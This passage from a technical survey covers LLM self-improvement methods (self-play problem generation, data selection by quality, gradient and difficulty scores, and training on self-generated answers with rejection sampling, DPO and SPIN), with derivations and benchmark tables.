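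Huang, Yu and colleagues also tried using one model for both of R-Zero's roles. This version peaked in the first round, at 47.3, and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Its pseudo-labels were less accurate in every round, perhaps because a model is overconfident about problems it wrote. Absolute Zero also uses one model, but Python computes its labels, so overconfidence can't affect them.

Self-play can also help when labelled data is available. Models trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems scored higher than models trained on the labelled problems alone, by 2.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

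### Why harder problems get worse labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues estimated how often R-Zero's pseudo-labels were right by having GPT-4o answer 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treating its answers as correct. By this measure, accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. A second check, with Google's Gemini as the reference, gave 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. Neither reference model is always right, and the two checks give different accuracy levels, but both show a steep decline.

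The problems got harder over the same period. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's problems right, but only 47% of the third round's.

On harder problems, a common mistake can outvote the correct answer. Suppose a problem has one tempting wrong answer, and the solver answers nine times and takes the majority. The majority is right about 90% of the time when the solve rate is 70%, but only 27% of the time when it is 40%, which is worse than taking a single answer. When the wrong answers are scattered, voting can still pick the correct answer at a lower solve rate, but it still gets less reliable as problems get harder.

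R-Zero's reward and filter both favour problems whose labels tend to be less reliable. Near-unanimous answers usually make the most trustworthy labels, but problems that produce them earn the proposer little reward, and the filter keeps them out of the training set.

Wrong labels do not fully explain the later decline, though. The smallest model's score began to fall after a round in which 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 49% correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the models may also be losing diversity or amplifying their own biases.

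### Adding documents, examples and better feedback

Most attempts to improve self-play bring in something the model lacks. In SPICE (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), the proposer writes questions from documents in a large corpus, and the solver has to answer without seeing the documents. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) argues that a proposer without such a source cannot set problems beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors. A document can also supply an answer that does not depend on the solver's vote.

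A small amount of human data can help too. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which uses a few human-labelled examples. The proposer sees some of them when it writes problems, and the solver trains on them alongside synthetic problems. With R-Few, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 3.0 points higher on maths than with R-Zero. The examples probably help by keeping the generated problems close to ones people would consider sensible.

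In SOAR, which Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, a teacher model writes problems for a student and is rewarded for the student's measured progress on a set of hard problems. This avoids a weakness in both rewards described above, which use difficulty as a stand-in for usefulness and so can favour an ambiguous problem that looks ideally difficult but teaches nothing. However, SOAR needs more compute, because measuring progress requires training a student first, and it needs trustworthy answers to the hard problems.

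Like EnvScaler, SPADE has a model write environments as Python programs, but it keeps training this designer model along with the agent. The designer draws on documents from a pretraining corpus and on a memory of its earlier environments. It also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward, which estimates how useful the environment is for training, is the gap between the agent's average reward with the hint and without it. If the agent averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.2 without it, the designer's reward is 0.6. The reward is zero for environments that are impossible even with the hint or easy without it. However, a hint that gives away the answer could produce a high reward for a task far beyond the agent's ability.

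With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the strongest fixed-environment baseline on eight tests of maths, science, code and reasoning. It also raised the score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use, by 13.9 points.

### Training the judge as well

None of this helps much with creative writing or personal advice, where no answer is simply correct. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a reward model, which they call a judge, to score the answers. The solver earns the judge's score, while the proposer earns more when the solver scores badly. A fixed judge may eventually fail to distinguish good answers from better ones, so Chu and colleagues retrain it every round on two kinds of answer pairs:

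- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same problem, because only the solver trains to answer problems.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subproblems should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

These rankings are based on how the answers were made, so the judge is not simply trained on its own judgements. To check the rankings, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. The solver's answer won 88% of the decided comparisons at first and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21% in the first round and stayed below half for three rounds, so most of those labels were initially wrong, but it later won 70% to 80%.

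| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero at its best | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Scores levelled off after about three rounds with a fixed judge, but rose through all ten when the judge was retrained. Even the fixed judge gave better results than R-Zero, so much of the advantage came from the judge itself. It started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preference data that people and AI systems had curated, so "zero data" is an overstatement. Language models also mark the open-ended tests, and they may share some of the judge's preferences.

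### Why self-play stalls

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the training data as R-Zero's performance declines. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, assess 200 of the proposer's problems from each round. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and the rest had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. Among the problems that R-Zero's filter kept in the fifth round, only 27.6% were valid. The filter selects problems that split the solver's answers, and flawed problems probably tend to do so.

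Li and colleagues tested whether invalid problems do harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both versions contained the same 766 valid problems. The remaining 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second. The model scored 49.9 on maths after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original. This is good evidence that invalid problems contribute to the decline, although a stronger model's repairs may have improved the problems in other ways too.

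The problems also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training problems in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it missed much of this repetition and split the most common type into 22 separate groups.

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, addresses both faults. They first train the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed problems, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, let u be the share of the solver's replies that reject a problem, and s the share that agree on the most common answer when it then tries to solve it. The proposer earns

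- ½ − u, which is negative, if more than half of the replies reject the problem;
- 0 if the problem is valid but repeats another;
- the smaller of s and 1 − s otherwise.

To detect repeats, a frozen copy of the original model compares each problem with eight others from the batch. A problem has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch shares its type, but only a 6% chance if 30% does.

The 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.2 on maths before any self-play. After ten rounds, it scored 51.9 with R-Quest and 34.6 with R-Zero. Teaching the solver to spot invalid problems added only 0.9 points by itself, so most of R-Quest's gain came during self-play. R-Quest eventually collapsed without the validity check and declined more mildly without the repetition check. Stricter repetition control, with 16 comparisons per problem, lowered the score, perhaps because it also rejected useful harder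 variants.

A second explanation concerns information. Liu, Qi and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that self-play keeps improving a model only if its data brings a gain in learnable information. Wang and colleagues propose a way to measure such a gain. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's problems and answers, and then test how well it predicts the next round's. If ℓ is the small model's average loss per token, the gain in round t is

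C_t = ℓ(data from round t) − ℓ(data from round t − 1).

If the small model fitted the earlier round perfectly, this would equal

KL(P_t ‖ P_{t−1}) + H(P_t) − H(P_{t−1}),

where P_t is the distribution of the data in round t. The KL term measures how far the new data departs from the old, and H, the entropy, measures how varied each round's data is. C_t can therefore be close to zero even when the data has changed, if it has also become less varied.

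Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. C_t reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. By the end, the share of problems solved on a single attempt had fallen from 43% to 29%, and pass@8 from 75% to 56%. The average number of different correct solutions in eight samples per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. In six self-training methods, including STaR, C_t dropped below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

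The researchers also built a method that gives more weight to novel examples and stops training when C_t stays low for two rounds. A model trained this way scored 53.6 on maths, compared with 50.2 without either change. Stopping alone accounted for 2.3 points of the 3.4-point gain, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the decline. Adding selected outside data after the stopping point raised the score by another 2.1 points.

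Both studies find that the training data deteriorates inside the loop and that comparing wording does not reliably reveal it. In Wang and colleagues' runs, two common measures of variety in wording fluctuated but did not reveal the decline. Wang and colleagues emphasise the data's lack of novelty and propose stopping the loop or bringing in outside data, while Li and colleagues emphasise validity as well as variety and propose controlling which problems the loop rewards and keeps. C_t cannot replace a validity check, because a nonsensical problem can still be hard to predict and so count as new information.

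R-Quest's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. It avoided R-Zero's collapse, but its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and five more rounds added only 0.3 points. Bad problems may explain most of the collapse, while a shortage of new information may explain why the score stays flat once the collapse is avoided.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between data gating, which controls what enters training, and reward grounding, which ties the reward to something reliable. It describes their roles as unequal. R-Quest mainly changes the gate, since majority votes still supply its labels, while J-Zero mainly changes the reward.

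The two controls are hard to separate in practice, because a solver that trains on bad problems also becomes a worse source of labels. In round ten, R-Quest's majority votes were right on 54.7% of valid problems, and R-Zero's on 2.1%. J-Zero and R-Quest both did better when the model that checks the data kept training with the rest of the loop. Freezing J-Zero's judge lowered its score on checkable tasks by 1.7 points, and freezing R-Quest's validity checker lowered its maths score by the same amount.

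## Choosing which data to train on

R-Zero's decline came largely from the training problems that its filter accepted. Selection is the step in the loop that determines whether to train on each candidate, whether that is a web page, a problem or an answer. A selector usually scores each candidate and then applies a rule, such as keeping everything above a threshold, keeping the top few percent, or drawing high-scoring candidates more often. Yang and colleagues distinguish scores computed once, before training, from scores recomputed as the model changes. One-off scores take less computation but can go out of date, because an example that was informative in the first round may be trivial by the fifth.

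### Filtering answers with an imperfect verifier

The most direct signal for choosing data is correctness. In rejection sampling, the model answers a problem many times and a verifier selects which answers to keep, as the answer key did in STaR. Verifiers can pass wrong answers, because unit tests miss bugs and judges can be fooled.

The damage depends on the problem as well as the verifier. Let p be the solve rate, a the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Of all the answers sampled, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

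pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, it accepts the following.

| Solve rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

So the same verifier gives dirtier data on harder problems, even though its error rates haven't changed. Hard problems simply produce more wrong answers for it to let through. Writing the result as odds makes this easier to see:

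odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × a/b.

This verifier multiplies the odds by nine at any solve rate. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 become only 1 to 1.

Sampling more answers doesn't raise the share that are right, because the accepted right and wrong answers grow in proportion. At a solve rate of 0.1, the verifier would have to accept only about 1.1% of wrong answers, instead of 10%, to bring the data back to 90% right. Requiring answers to pass two independent checks with the original error rates would also work, since each pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine, but two verdicts from the same judge are rarely independent. The calculation assumes that wrong answers to hard problems are no more convincing than wrong answers to easy ones. If they are more convincing, an even larger share of the accepted answers will be wrong.

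Hard problems also yield fewer right answers in total, so filtered data can skew towards easy problems over successive rounds.

### Agreement among samples

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested LMSI, a method that selects training data without an answer key. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each training question. The researchers kept every solution that reached the most common answer, even if that answer was wrong. They put each of these solutions into four formats, with and without written reasoning and with and without worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned PaLM on the result.

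The filter worked because larger majorities were more often right on the GSM8K training questions. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they added fewer examples. A question contributes 30 solutions if 30 of its 32 agree, but eight if only eight agree.

The table gives accuracy for a single answer and for a majority vote. DROP tests reading comprehension with arithmetic, OpenBookQA tests common sense, and ANLI-A3 tests the ability to judge whether one statement follows from another.

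| Test | Single answer, before and after | Majority vote, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% → 73.5% | 74.4% → 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% → 76.2% | 78.2% → 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% → 93.0% | 90.0% → 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% → 67.3% | 63.4% → 67.9% |

After training, a single GSM8K answer was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the model learning to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Single-answer accuracy rose much less, to 61.6%, when the model trained on answers without the written reasoning. When PaLM trained on questions it had written itself, single-answer accuracy rose to 66.2%.

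These results cover one round of training, after which the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2. Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute the rise to less varied output. This could make voting less reliable in later rounds, because agreement among similar solutions is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* that the correct answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. They replaced the vote with a small ranking model that uses five features, covering how often an answer occurs, how close it is in meaning to the others and how consistent the reasoning behind it is. With the same amount of sampling, the ranking model was more accurate than voting on three datasets. They used it only to answer questions, but its scores could also be used to filter training data.

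### Quality ratings from a model

A web page has no correct answer to check or vote on. Developers can ask a strong model to rate pages instead, but rating every page costs too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million, even with Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash. Developers usually have the strong model rate a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict its ratings.

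FineWeb-Edu itself was the product of this method, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes:

1. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt asked it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. The developers trained a simple regression model to predict these ratings from each page's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They used 410,000 of the pages and kept the rest for testing.
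3. They ran the classifier over the full FineWeb collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

Filtering cut the data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and took 6,000 hours on H100 processors. The developers then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of the filtered and unfiltered collections. Filtering raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

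The prompt defined what counted as "quality" here. The classifier favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on unfiltered pages was better at predicting text from Reddit and other broad web sources, while the one trained on educational pages was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The classifier's F1 score of 82% measures agreement with Llama's ratings, not human ratings.

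More recent classifiers rate separately the qualities that a single score combines. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) distils a model's comparisons between pairs of texts into a rater with 4 billion parameters, which scored 322 million documents from a version of FineWeb-Edu. The paper's training experiments used only documents that scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. If the three scores were unrelated, an eighth of the documents would pass.

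### Gradient similarity to a target task

A good text may still be irrelevant to the skill a developer wants. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate relevance from the effect that training on an example would have. The gradient of a model's loss gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. With the simplest training rule, one step on example z changes the loss on a target example z′ by about

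−η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩,

where η is the step size and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. If they do, training on z should also reduce the loss on z′.

LESS makes two changes to this formula. Developers normally use a training rule called Adam, which adjusts each step using past gradients, so LESS replaces ∇ℓ(z) with Adam's update, Γ(z). Short responses also tend to have larger gradients, so the dot product would favour them regardless of content. LESS therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their length. The score is

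score(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)),

where θᵢ are the weights after the i-th pass of a short warm-up run and ηᵢ is the average step size in that pass.

Xia and colleagues began with a warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the data. They then compressed every gradient to 8,192 numbers and compared each training example with a handful of examples from the target task. They kept the best-scoring 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples.

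| Model and test | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

TyDiQA has questions in nine languages, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training on the selected 5% gave better results than training on the full dataset in five of nine comparisons, counting those with a third model, Llama 2 13B. This suggests that some of the discarded data made the models worse.

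LESS also selects different examples from those that simpler methods find. For a Bengali question about a passage, a search based on word frequencies returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English example that also required answering a question from a passage.

LESS scores every example separately, so a duplicate of a high-scoring example scores just as high, although it adds little. Xia and colleagues caution that a lower loss on the target examples does not always mean better answers.

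### Difficulty

Proposer rewards in self-play favour problems of suitable difficulty, and a filter can do the same for problems that already exist. For a right-or-wrong reward, the solve rate p shows how much there is to learn from. The reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Since r² equals r, the average of r² is also p, and the variance is

Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

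This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at p = 0.5, where its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero.

Variance matters because of how GRPO compares answers to the same problem. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, a share p of the answers has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and the rest have −p/√(p(1 − p)). Ignoring signs, the average is

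2√(p(1 − p)),

which also peaks at 0.5. The peak is broad. At a solve rate of 0.2 or 0.8, the average is still 80% of its maximum, although at 0.05 it is only 44%.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested how wide a range of solve rates to allow when choosing maths problems to train Qwen2.5-3B on. At each training step, the model tried each problem 16 times, and the researchers kept problems with a solve rate in the range until they had 16 for that step.

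| Problems kept | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Solved at least once but not always | 27.3 |
| Solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Only the hardest or only the easiest removed (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

The differences between neighbouring bands are too small to show which band is better. One of the tests, AIME, has so few problems that one more correct answer adds 0.7 points to the average. But a middle band also helped a model with 7 billion parameters, raising its average from 39.6 to 41.8.

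The solve rates have to be current. When the researchers measured them before training and kept only problems with rates from 0.2 to 0.8, the average was between 26.3 and 28.4, depending on which model they used to measure difficulty and whether they also ordered the problems by difficulty.

Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument similar to the one behind R-Zero's reward. Let π be the starting policy, and π* the best policy when a penalty of strength β discourages moving away from π. They state that the distance between the two, KL(π ‖ π*), is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). Their own exact formula for this distance is

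log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β,

and it contradicts the claim. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the distance is 4.3, but the supposed minimum is 12.5. The simpler expression is a good approximation only when β is large. When β is small, the distance peaks at a solve rate close to β, which means on hard problems. The case for a middle band therefore rests on how GRPO computes advantages and on the experiments.

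The best range of solve rates may also differ when a model writes new problems based on old ones. *Question Begets Question* (2026) compared starting sets of competition maths problems over 20 rounds. When the model started from problems it solved one to seven times out of 16, its score rose to 14.2% halfway through and then fell back to its starting level. When it started from problems solved one to 15 times, its score peaked early at 13.3% and then fluctuated between about 10% and 12%. The model kept improving to the end only when it started from problems it already solved often but not reliably. The verifier calculation gives one reason to favour easier problems in general. A solve rate of 0.5 gives the most variance, but higher solve rates give cleaner data.

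### Selectors that learn

The rules so far are fixed in advance. A learned selector adjusts its choices according to how training is going. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must work out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Each "machine" is a category of problems, such as a difficulty level, and the payoff is how much the model seems to learn from it. Their method, SEC, keeps a running value Q(c) for every category c, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

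1. Draw categories with probability proportional to e^(Q(c)/τ), and pick random problems from them. A larger τ makes the choice more even.
2. Have the model answer the problems, and train it with GRPO.
3. For each category drawn, compute r(c), the average size of the advantages, ignoring signs.
4. Replace Q(c) with αr(c) + (1 − α)Q(c), where α sets how quickly old values fade.

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, SEC gives the highest score to problems the model solves about half the time. It therefore starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. Unlike Bae and colleagues' filter, SEC needs no extra answers, because it uses advantages that GRPO already computes.

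The table compares SEC with random selection. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, Zebra a logic puzzle and ARC-1D a test of finding rules in sequences. All three results are for problems one level harder than any in training.

| Test | 3 billion parameters, random → SEC | 7 billion parameters, random → SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% → 54.2% | 56.6% → 55.5% |
| Zebra | 28.5% → 34.5% | 32.1% → 35.5% |
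| ARC-1D | 31.3% → 38.1% | 43.6% → 41.8% |
| MATH500 | 66.8% → 67.2% | 77.4% → 76.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% → 10.0% | 13.8% → 17.5% |

The smaller model gained clearly on the puzzles, but the larger one did slightly worse on three of the five tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle the harder problems, so it needs less guidance. The AIME gains amount to about one problem out of 30. SEC was more useful when the smaller model trained on all three puzzles at once. The model's Countdown score collapsed midway through training under random selection but stayed stable under SEC.

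A second kind of selector predicts the influence of each example. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, built one for pretraining, where the candidates are web pages:

1. Take the partly trained model M and a sample of pages. For each page x, train a copy of M on x for one step, and measure how much its loss falls on a set of reference tasks: I(x) = L(M) − L(M after training on x).
2. Train BERT-base, a small and much cheaper language model, to predict I(x) from the text of the page.
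3. Score the whole collection with it, and draw 20% of the pages, favouring those with high scores.
4. Pretrain M on these pages for 10,000 steps, and then return to the first step.

Like LESS, MATES estimates how an example affects the loss on a target. But it measures the effect directly for only a few pages and predicts it for the rest. It updates these predictions during training because the most useful pages change as the model learns. Across nine tests, it raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with a billion. The gains are small, but Yu, Das and Xiong estimate that random selection needs about twice as much total computation to reach the same accuracy.

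SEC and MATES keep the selector separate from the model it serves. Yang and colleagues found the same separation in every learned selector they surveyed, and describe a single model that both learns and chooses its own data as an open direction. LMSI selects data by a vote over the model's own answers, but the voting rule never improves. R-Quest comes closer to a single model because its solver also judges which problems are valid, but it relies on a separate model to catch repeats.

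### When selection repays its cost

Scoring data uses computation that could have gone into training. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, compared selection methods under a budget that covers both scoring and training. They fine-tuned over 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on data chosen for particular tasks. They measured the computation used for scoring in forward passes, each a single run of the model over an example.

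| Method | How it scores an example | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Words shared with the target examples | 0 |
| Embeddings | Similarity in meaning, from a very small model | Close to 0 |
| Perplexity | How well a language model predicts the text | 1 |
| Gradients (LESS) | Similarity of training effects | 3 |

If the model that scores the data is as large as the one being trained, scoring an example by its gradient takes as much computation as training on it, which is about three forward passes. Scoring every example and then training on a selected 5% therefore takes about 1.05 times the computation of training on all of them once. If the scoring model is ten times smaller, the total falls to about 0.15 times.

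When Yin and Rush counted only the compute used for training, LESS, the gradient method, gave the best results. When they also counted the compute used for selection, word matching and embeddings were better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and gradients were better only when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the data for a 70-billion-parameter model. From curves fitted to these results, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about five times larger than the scoring model for perplexity to be worth the extra compute, and about ten times larger for gradients.

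LESS can also spread its computation across several tasks, since it can store its gradients and compare them with new targets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, though, it had to be reused for 10 tasks to match the methods that need less computation, and for 20 to beat them. The extra computation is even harder to justify in pretraining, because there is much more data to score. In the *MATES* comparison, using LESS for the smaller model took 39 times as much computation as random selection and raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

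*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) also treats the amount of data as part of the choice. With a fixed number of training steps, a smaller set means repeating each example more often, so the best subset depends on the compute budget.

Stored scores are less useful in a self-improvement loop, because each round brings new candidates and a changed model. Signals that training already produces, such as GRPO's solve rates, take no extra computation to obtain, but using them to select data can still require a lot of it. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, training only on problems with solve rates from 0.4 to 0.6 reached the same validation score as unfiltered training in less than half as many steps. But so many problems fell outside that range that the model had to generate far more answers to fill each batch, so training took longer overall.

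## Updating the model on its own output

Selection produces a set of answers, each with a verdict, and how training can use the verdicts depends on their form. If a check only accepts or rejects, the model can learn to imitate the accepted answers. Ranked answers suit preference training, and numerical scores suit reinforcement learning. When the verdict is text, such as an error message, a copy of the model that is given the text can teach another copy to answer without it.

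### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a close relative of STaR called ReST-EM:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each maths problem, or 64 to each programming problem.
2. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key or passes the unit tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. Keep at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate.
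4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on them, and use the result to sample the next round.

They left out STaR's hints, which in early trials produced many right answers with wrong reasoning.

"EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Let π_t be the policy in round t, r(y) the reward for answer y, and p the solve rate on a problem. The expectation step forms the distribution of the model's correct answers,

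q(y) = r(y) π_t(y) / p.

Rejection sampling does exactly this. The maximisation step adjusts the weights θ to make answers drawn from q as probable as possible, as fine-tuning does.

To see why this should help, note that any policy π_θ satisfies

log(solve rate of π_θ) ≥ −KL(q ‖ π_θ),

where KL measures how far π_θ is from q. For π_t itself, both sides equal log p. Fine-tuning shrinks the KL term, so the solve rate cannot end up below p. The guarantee assumes that fine-tuning finds the best weights and counts every problem equally, and it covers only the training problems.

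ReST-EM is also a form of reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward, J = Σ π_θ(y) r(y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)],

where the average runs over answers sampled from π_θ. With a reward of 0 or 1, wrong answers drop out, and each right answer contributes ∇log π_θ(y), the same gradient as fine-tuning on that answer. So a fine-tuning step on accepted answers is a policy-gradient step, as long as the answers come from the current weights. ReST-EM meets this condition only loosely, because it samples once per round, takes many steps on the same answers and restarts from the original weights. In exchange, it can generate its data in bulk.

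PaLM 2-L, the larger of Google's models in the study, improved its accuracy on MATH by 6.3 percentage points. It reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so sampling again from the improved model helped a little. On APPS, a set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered the test score. Accuracy on the 2,342 training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting.

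Singh and colleagues also compared training on model-written and human-written solutions to the same set of about 5,000 maths questions, with one solution per question. Training on the model-written solutions produced the better model, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would have written itself.

### Training on ranked pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss follows from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from a reference policy π_ref. If β sets the penalty for moving, the best policy satisfies

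π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + C,

where C is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO then assumes that answer y_w beats answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The unknown C cancels, leaving a loss that needs no separate reward model:

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

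Training usually starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss only to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model produce its own preference pairs. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, each time out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO.

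On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Maths and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weakness in maths by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

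Two rounds of training were too few to show where the gains level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compares its method with a version of Self-Rewarding over four rounds on Llama 3 8B. Its method also trains the model to judge answers. The model scores each answer up to 11 times, then takes the answer whose scores vary most and compares its judgements of that answer in pairs. The judgements it rates best and worst become another DPO pair. Because model judges favour long answers, both methods choose the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred answer.

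| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-Rewarding gained 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth. Meta-Rewarding was still gaining in the fourth, although only its first two rounds included training on pairs of judgements. These results fit the explanation that an unimproved judge limits Self-Rewarding, but a single run of four rounds is weak evidence, and the scores all depend on GPT-4's preferences.

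### Human answers as a fixed target

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no judge. It uses essentially the DPO loss, but the preferred answer is always human-written and the rejected one always comes from the previous round's model. That model also serves as the reference model.

At the start of a round, the average gradient is

−(β/2) ( E_human[∇log π] − E_model[∇log π] ).

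The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the model's own answers, is zero at the first step because probabilities sum to one, so this step points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the human answers. As the round goes on, SPIN, unlike fine-tuning, also lowers the probability of answers that the old model tended to give.

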